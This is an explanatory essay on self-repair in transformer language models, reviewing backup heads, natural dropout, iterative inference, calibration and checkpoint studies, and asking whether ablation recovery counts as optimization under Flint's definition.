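*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of name mover 9.9 grew roughly linearly as GPT-2 small received further training on the indirect-object task, until an abrupt shift. The paper suggests dropout and a growing number of backup heads as the combined cause, but calls for further tests. The head's own direct effect may also have grown, in which case the self-repair score could rise even if the model restored the same share of the lost effect.

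### Natural dropout

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might have an effect like that of ordinary dropout, which they call "natural dropout". Gradient descent updates might occasionally break one component while improving something else. A component that could take over would then be useful during training, even if it was never useful afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

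Components change roles during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed circuits in Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training and found that the algorithm for identifying indirect objects stayed the same even when individual components changed. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) ranked the heads that matter most for grammatical agreement in Pythia-410M. The top three changed in every training run, and in some runs the model got worse at the task and then relearned it.

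This turnover is compatible with natural dropout but doesn't establish it. If heads gradually take over each other's roles, the rest of the model never has to compensate for the sudden loss of a head. The causation could also be reversed, with existing redundancy allowing heads to drift without much effect on performance. In the runs where the model had to relearn agreement, no backup had fully taken over.

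Gradient descent also responds only to the current loss, so it can't build a backup before a component fails. The failure would have to come first and raise the loss. Training would then strengthen another route to the answer, and if the component later recovered, both routes would remain. Testing this would take checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training) close enough together to catch components failing. One could then check whether those components are the ones with backups at the end of training.

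### Overlapping evidence in the text

The training text may be the cause instead. A newspaper report about a baseball game contains many clues to its subject, and each helps predict later words. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, argue that training on such text produces separate units that estimate the same hidden fact from different clues.

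If the clues have diminishing returns, losing one unit reduces the output by less than that unit's share of the evidence. Suppose the output is the square root of the total evidence, and two units each supply 1. Together they give √2 ≈ 1.41, and either one alone gives 1. Removing one halves the evidence but reduces the output by only 29%.

Rohweder and colleagues trained small transformers on two artificial languages with the same surface statistics. Only one language had a hidden variable connecting all the segments of a sequence. Compensation for ablated heads was much stronger in models trained on that language than in models trained on the other, where it was close to zero. When whole layers were ablated, the difference was too weak to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. In a larger experiment, a model trained on an artificial grammar with nested structure compensated,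 while one trained on flat sequences did not.

The flat languages also demanded less of a model, though, so models trained on them may have had less use for many of their heads and less to compensate for. The accompanying theorem implies that removing one of these units shouldn't lower the right token's score on average, but ablations in Chinchilla 7B usually did lower it. Still, the experiments suggest that the structure of the text affects how much compensation a model develops, even without deliberate damage during training.

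### Iterative inference

The iterative inference hypothesis doesn't require damage either. In the version that Rushing and Nanda discuss, the residual stream holds a guess at the answer, and each layer updates it to reduce its error. Heads in several layers can do the same task, such as copying a name. An early component writes a signal that the task needs doing. The first capable head does the task and probably writes another signal that it is complete. If an experimenter ablates that head, it writes no completion signal, so a later head can do the task instead.

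Such heads could be useful in ordinary runs. On some texts, for example, the necessary information might become available only after the usual name movers have run, so a later head would have to copy the name.

Rushing and Nanda had already seen the backup name movers copy names on ordinary text. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names on the indirect-object task too. Both groups of heads therefore seem to respond to the same cue.

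Feeding a later head an earlier version of the residual stream gives it the same input as zero-ablating every attention and MLP layer in between. The experiment therefore can't show that the name movers' output, rather than something else those layers wrote, normally suppresses the backup heads.

McDougall and colleagues' work partly fills this gap. Most backup heads respond to an unidentified part of the name movers' output, which could be a signal that the task is complete. But these heads respond little to the direction that makes "Mary" more likely, which is some evidence against the idea that they read the current answer and correct its error.

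Any such signal probably comes in degrees, given the gradual response that Gong and colleagues found in the backups.

Some heads don't fit the hypothesis. In the indirect-object circuit, the heads that steer the name movers away from "John" are part of a sequence of steps that must happen in order, and it is hard to see how a later layer could do the same job. Rushing and Nanda also cite the apparent lack of repair for induction and previous-token heads as evidence against the hypothesis, and conclude that many heads may not be doing iterative tasks.

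This argument also risks circularity. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that process tables, cites self-repair as support for iterative inference. If iterative inference is meant to explain self-repair, self-repair can't also be the main evidence for it. Rushing and Nanda cite separate evidence that the right token's logit builds up over many layers, but the same build-up would occur if each layer added a little support without using the other layers' output.

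### Side effects of ordinary processing

Compensation might also be a by-product of something that helps in every forward pass. Three proposals of this kind explain different observations:

| Source | Use in ordinary runs | What it could explain | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Keeps the scale of the stream under control | Logits that rise when ablation shortens the stream | Backup heads taking over |
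| Calibration | Holds back overconfident predictions | Later parts suppressing the answer less after an ablation | Heads that add new support for the answer |
| Noise control | Removes interference between features | Small displacements having little effect | Recovery from losing a whole component |

Compensation through normalization is the clearest example of a by-product, since normalization is a fixed operation that the model doesn't have to learn. But Gong and colleagues' test with frozen normalization factors showed that it doesn't account for the backup name movers.

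Calibration is a good explanation for parts that oppose the answer. Suppose only two words are possible, and the model raises its confidence in one of them from 90% to 99%. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, so it falls by about 0.10 if the favoured word is right and rises by about 2.30 if it is wrong. The extra confidence lowers the average loss only if the model is right more than 96% of the time, so it helps to have a part that opposes a prediction more strongly as the prediction gets stronger. Ablating the source of the prediction would then reduce that opposition, whether or not the model had ever been damaged before.

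The erasing MLP layers in Chinchilla 7B may work this way. Ahmad and colleagues also compare their counterweights to neurons that other researchers have found to reduce a model's confidence. A useful check would be to disable the counterweights on ordinary text, which should make the model overconfident if they serve to calibrate it.

Superposition would require error correction in the form of noise control. McGrath and colleagues suggest superposition as an alternative to natural dropout, but don't say how it would produce the Hydra effect. Noise filtering absorbs small displacements, and ablating three name movers is a much larger change. Filtering also doesn't obviously explain why another head would then supply the missing name.

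### What training checkpoints show

Patrawala and colleagues looked for adjacent-layer correction at seven checkpoints from each of three OLMo models. OLMo 7B showed no consistent correction 5% of the way through training. By 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, correction had appeared between middle layers, and it then grew stronger and spread to more layers. The two OLMo 2 models followed the same progression.

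Activation plateaus also develop with training. Janiak and colleagues blended activations from 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. In randomly initialized networks, the output changed almost in proportion to the blend. As training went on, the flat regions and the jump between them became sharper. This sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Larger models also generally had sharper boundaries between the flat regions.

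Rohweder and colleagues found compensation for ablated layers in the deeper layers of OLMo-1B very early in training, and mainly in the middle layers by the end. Counterweights also seem to form during pretraining, because Ahmad and colleagues saw the same response in versions of their four models that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. None of these experiments followed individual backup heads from their first appearance.

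The checkpoints support the claim that training produces correction and plateaus, which are absent or nearly absent at the start. They don't show that training selected either one for its ability to repair damage. A layer might learn to cancel part of the previous layer's output because this improves ordinary predictions, and the cancellation would still weaken if an experimenter removed that output.

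Patrawala and colleagues note that correction strengthened despite weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights unless they help reduce the loss. This suggests the correction is useful in ordinary runs, or accompanies something that is. They leave open whether the correction is an efficient way to process text or a workaround for limits in the transformer's design.

Researchers could test whether training selects for repair by training otherwise identical models with heads disabled at random, at a different rate for each model, and then measuring self-repair. If training does select for repair, models trained at higher rates should show more of it. Any repair in a model trained with no heads disabled would need another explanation. Liu and colleagues have released models that differ in dropout rate, so a rough version of this experiment wouldn't require any new training.

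## Whether self-repair restores a target or reflects redundancy

How training produced compensation doesn't settle whether it restores a target, because outcome-based definitions depend only on where a system ends up after a disturbance. Under these definitions, a backup that arose by accident could count as restoring a target, and selection by training doesn't guarantee that a backup will.

The published positions closest to this question seem to contradict each other. McGrath and colleagues write that language models show "not just redundancy but actively self-repairing computations", while Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is the passive release of a coupling that already existed.

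But the two papers use "active" and "passive" differently. McGrath and colleagues call repair active because a later layer changes its output after the ablation, whereas a duplicate's output would stay the same. Ahmad and colleagues call it passive because the weights already contained the rule that produces the change. Every response in a network with fixed weights follows such a rule, so both descriptions can be true of the same layer. Finlayson and colleagues combine the two ideas when they describe passive dynamics that correct errors.

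None of these papers checks its results against a definition of optimization. Applying Flint's definition requires choosing what counts as time, the state and the target, and those choices are made by analysis rather than experiment.

### Layers as time, the stream as the state

Reading depth as time has precedents. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reviews work that treats the forward pass as a dynamical system, in which each layer makes an update of the form

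new stream = stream + f(stream)

This resembles Euler's method, which traces a moving object's path by adding up many small steps. In this analogy, the states after successive layers form a trajectory.

But each layer has its own function f, so the rule that updates the state changes with depth. The system could still return to a target, since we can treat the layer number as part of the state. However, a return after a disturbance at one depth is weak evidence about what happens after a disturbance at another.

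The state has to include the residual stream at every token position, because attention brings in information from earlier positions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the state for a ten-token prompt has 40,960 numbers. The logit alone isn't enough, because later layers read the whole stream, not just the direction that sets one token's score.

Flint insists on analysing a complete physical system, so as not to study only the inert part of it. Here that system includes the hardware and the weights as well as the whole stream. The weights and hardware are the engine and the stream is what the engine acts on, much as in the square-root program.

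Ablation overwrites data in flight and leaves the weights alone, so it is the kind of disturbance that Flint describes. If an experimenter replaces a component's output c with c̃, the stream just after that component becomes

disturbed stream = clean stream + (c̃ − c)

An ablation is one way of displacing the residual stream, so experiments that rotate, blend or push activations are relevant to self-repair even if they don't disable any component.

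One could also see disabling a head as damage to the model's machinery rather than to an intermediate result. Within a single forward pass the two are the same, because the head runs only once and disabling it amounts to overwriting its output. The difference matters when a model writes a long answer and the experimenter ablates the head at every token, which is more like removing a component than damaging a single result.

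### A target that depends on the prompt

The target is the hardest thing to choose. An obvious candidate is a small region around the clean run's output, and by that standard a self-repair score already measures a return to the target. In Rushing and Nanda's worked example, the ablation would lower the logit by 0.5 if nothing else responded, but the logit is only 0.2 lower at the end of the pass, so 60% of the displacement along that one direction has disappeared.

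Returning to the clean output is too easy a target, because even a function that ignores its input does so after any disturbance. The toy cancellation network does as well as the backup network, but only because its later part would have cancelled most of the missing signal anyway.

McGrath and colleagues separate the two cases with a toy model of their own. A component x normally equals u, which stands for the prompt, and the output is

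y = x + f(x, u)

In a simple model of self-repair, y = x + f, where x equals a prompt-dependent value u unless an experimenter sets it to zero. Two choices of f leave y unchanged by this ablation. If f = −x, y is zero on every prompt. If f is zero when x equals u and equals u otherwise, y always equals u. Only the second choice lets y carry information about the prompt.

A better target would therefore vary with the prompt but not with the disturbance. Suppose the output is the lead of "baseball" over "football", and P writes 1 for baseball players and −1 for footballers. Here are the cancellation network and two kinds of backup:

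| Network | Baseball player, clean | Baseball player, P ablated | Footballer, clean | Footballer, P ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Backup that can read the player's sport elsewhere | 1 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Backup that always adds 0.7 when P writes nothing | 1 | 0.7 | −1 | 0.7 |

With P ablated, the cancellation network gives the same output for both players. The first backup keeps 70% of the difference between them. The second backup does just as well on baseball players but gives the wrong sport for footballers. Someone who tested only baseball players could not tell the two backups apart.

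The backup name movers in GPT-2 small seem to meet this stricter standard. Wang and colleagues used random names, so no fixed guess could have kept the right name so far ahead after they disabled the name movers. The average restoration of 70% in Chinchilla 7B is harder to interpret, because part of it comes from weaker erasure, which helps whichever token the prompt favours but adds no new information about that token.

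### Why restoration needs redundancy

The backup that always adds 0.7 fails on footballers because it has no information about the player except what P writes. More generally, later layers cannot restore a difference between prompts that was present only in P's output. If two prompts produce exactly the same stream except for P's output, and an experimenter replaces that output with the same vector in both runs, every later layer receives identical input and writes identical output, so the model gives both prompts the same answer.

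A later part can therefore restore lost information only if that information also reaches it by another route, so restoration requires redundancy. This follows from how a forward pass works, not from an experiment. McGrath and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but their toy model relies on it, because f depends on u both directly and through x.

The second route doesn't have to be an exact copy. A spelling checker can detect and correct "basebalk" because very few strings of letters are words. Similarly, the separate basins that Finlayson and colleagues found could let a model correct a small displacement if ordinary text rarely produces the states between them.

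Patrawala and colleagues encounter a similar limit. A layer reads the sum of everything written before it, so it is unclear how it could isolate what the previous layer wrote or distinguish a displacement from an ordinary difference between two prompts. If a layer cancels every change along some direction, it also cancels the differences between prompts along that direction. Whatever remains along that direction must come from the rest of the stream.

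Redundancy doesn't guarantee a return, though. In the toy duplicates, the output stays at its clean value, so it never needs to return. *Defining optimization* lists a similar difficult case, a bottle of water with its cap on. The cap keeps the water in, but nothing brings back a drop that gets out. Flint excludes the capped bottle because its target set is no smaller than its basin. If only the output counts, the duplicates closely resemble the capped bottle.

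Flint's clearest examples of recovery rely on redundancy. The building crew can replace a missing wall because it still has the blueprint. A tree can grow a new trunk partly because every cell holds a copy of its DNA. If someone destroyed the wall and every record of where it stood, the crew could still build a wall, but it couldn't reliably build the right one.

*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) studies neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells that repeatedly update their states using the same small trained network, with each cell reading its neighbours. Damage pushed the system away from its usual recurring state, and it then moved back. During the recovery, the signals passing between cells became more redundant, meaning that the information they carried overlapped more. This sense of redundancy is narrower than having several routes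 to an output, but the result shows that a system can return to a target while using redundant signals.

The objection that self-repair is only redundancy counts against the claim that a model searches for a way to fix the damage. If a second head copies "Mary" whenever the first one hasn't, there is no need to suppose that anything compares possible answers and picks the best. But Flint's definition places no conditions on the mechanism, so redundancy alone can't show that the model fails to return to a target.

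### Whether the stream itself returns

Self-repair scores measure only one direction in the residual stream. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) compared the whole stream with that of an undisturbed run. They added a vector for a concept such as "origami" to the stream of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Over the following layers, the part of the difference along the added vector decayed roughly exponentially, and the stream's overall direction moved back towards that of the undisturbed run.

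This is better evidence of correction than a plateau. A displacement can seem to fade just because the rest of the residual stream grows, but Hahami and colleagues measured the absolute length of the component along the added vector, which growth elsewhere can't reduce. The later layers must therefore have written something that opposed it.

Even so, the model as a whole didn't return to its clean state. In another experiment, Hahami and colleagues added the vector to one of ten sentences and asked the model which one they had altered. It answered correctly up to 88% of the time when they added the vector at an early layer, compared with 10% by chance. If the stream at the final position had returned to its clean state, the model would have given the same answer whichever sentence they altered.

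In a version with five sentences, the provisional answer read from the model was right 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% by layer 20. The vector seems to fade over the same layers in which information about its location reaches the final position. A decline along the original direction is therefore not enough to show a return to a target.

Adding a vector is also a gentler test than ablation in one respect. Ablation can remove information that the answer depends on, whereas adding a vector leaves all the information from the prompt in place, so later layers only have to remove the added vector.

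*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) tested recovery at different depths by moving activations to other points in a simplified map of the stream's path and tracking where they went next. Activations moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 recovered fairly well towards the average undisturbed path. Those moved at layer 0 often ended up far from it, and those moved at the second-to-last layer recovered even less well.

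Activations moved at layer 0 did not recover best, even though they had the most layers ahead of them. A plausible explanation is that recovery requires both remaining layers and a second source of information. At layer 0, a token's embedding is the only record of that token, so there is nothing to recover it from. Near the end, there may be several copies but hardly any layers left to use them, whereas the middle layers have both other copies and enough layers to use them.

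This explanation is speculative, but it fits other results. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model Lad and colleagues tested. Punzo and colleagues found almost no backup after a cut that included the connection where information about the verb enters.

The average path is also a questionable target, because a model that returned every disturbed activation to the same average would lose whatever distinguished one prompt from another. The Wagner run counts as restoration only if it returns to its own path rather than to a typical one.

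A displaced state can also settle in a different state from the one it started in. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for refusing a request and another for complying with it. Pushing the activation into the refusal basin at a single token position was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. The square-root program can also settle on the wrong root after a large enough disturbance.

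Patrawala and colleagues found that layers can cancel changes along some directions and reinforce them along others, so the state may return unevenly even inside a basin. It can be stable along only some directions, like a ball on a saddle, which rolls back if pushed towards the front or rear but falls off if pushed to the side.

### Partial repair and fixed depth

Several other objections concern the word "tendency" in Flint's definition. Self-repair is usually incomplete, but it could still count as optimization, because Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree and a simple regulator can leave a permanent error. Whether it does then depends on how much error around the target we allow, as it did for the toy networks.

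Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varies from token to token, which is a more serious problem. A tendency can have exceptions, but then we need to know how often the model ends within the tolerance, and an average restored share doesn't show that.

Self-repair may not occur at all for some heads, such as the induction and previous-token heads that Rushing and Nanda mention. This is compatible with Flint's definition, which requires robustness along only some dimensions. In his example, a self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another part of the road, but not if someone changes critical values in its computer's memory.

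Any network ignores some changes to its internal state. If a few harmless changes are enough to meet the definition of an optimizing system, then meeting it proves little. The claim that language models are optimizing systems is too general to be useful, because it doesn't specify the model, the prompts, the disturbance or the target.

Flint allows a finite time limit, so the fixed number of layers is not an obstacle in itself. But having fixed layers rules out the simplest test of convergence, which is to wait longer and see whether the remaining error shrinks.

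Comparing ablations at different depths is a poor substitute. Early layers have the most layers after them, but they have little direct effect for a self-repair score to measure.

Looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, would allow a better test. An experimenter could ablate a head during one loop only, then run extra loops and compare the result with a clean run of the same length. If the gap kept shrinking, the model would be converging like the square-root program. If the gap levelled off above zero, the model would be correcting only part of the error, more like a radiator valve.

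Counting layers as time also makes it harder to defend Flint's claim that a network that identifies faces isn't an optimizing system. A robust network that gives the same name to a thousand slightly different photographs also takes many states to a small target, so it would qualify as an optimizing system about as well as a language model does.

We could either reject layers as a substitute for time or count self-repairing networks as weak cases of optimizing systems, like the marble in the bowl. *Defining optimization* acknowledges that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, so neither choice is clearly wrong. Counting them seems better, because the alternative would exclude real recovery only for happening in a fixed number of steps. But then a forward pass can meet the definition without doing anything unusual for a neural network.

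### Three claims about the same ablation

Much of the disagreement comes from using "self-repair" for three different claims:

| Claim | What it requires | Good example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated routes | Removing either route does little, and removing both does much more | Name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small |
| Eased cancellation | A later part opposes a signal in the clean run, and opposes it less once the signal is gone | Head 10.7, and the late MLP layers of Chinchilla 7B |
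| Return towards a set value | Later parts bring the output back to a value that depends on the prompt, after more than one kind of disturbance | Small displacements of natural activations |

All three claims can be true of the same ablation, so showing one doesn't rule out the others. For example, disabling the name movers leaves other routes to "Mary" open and weakens the suppression of "Mary", and the final output ends up close to its clean value.

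The three explanations of self-repair support different conclusions. If the model has duplicate routes, ablating one component understates what that component does. If ablation weakens cancellation elsewhere in the model, part of the measured repair is a signal the model would normally have removed. Only a return towards a set value gives a reason to call the forward pass an optimizing system.

The backup name movers are a borderline case. They restore a value that depends on the prompt, but it isn't clear that they would respond to other disturbances. One could test this by leaving the name movers intact and adding a vector that lowers the lead of "Mary" just before the backups run. If the backups then copied "Mary" more strongly, they would be correcting the answer itself, whereas no change would mean they respond only to the loss of the name movers. McDougall and colleagues' results suggest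 that most of them would not change, because they hardly react to the direction that makes "Mary" more likely.
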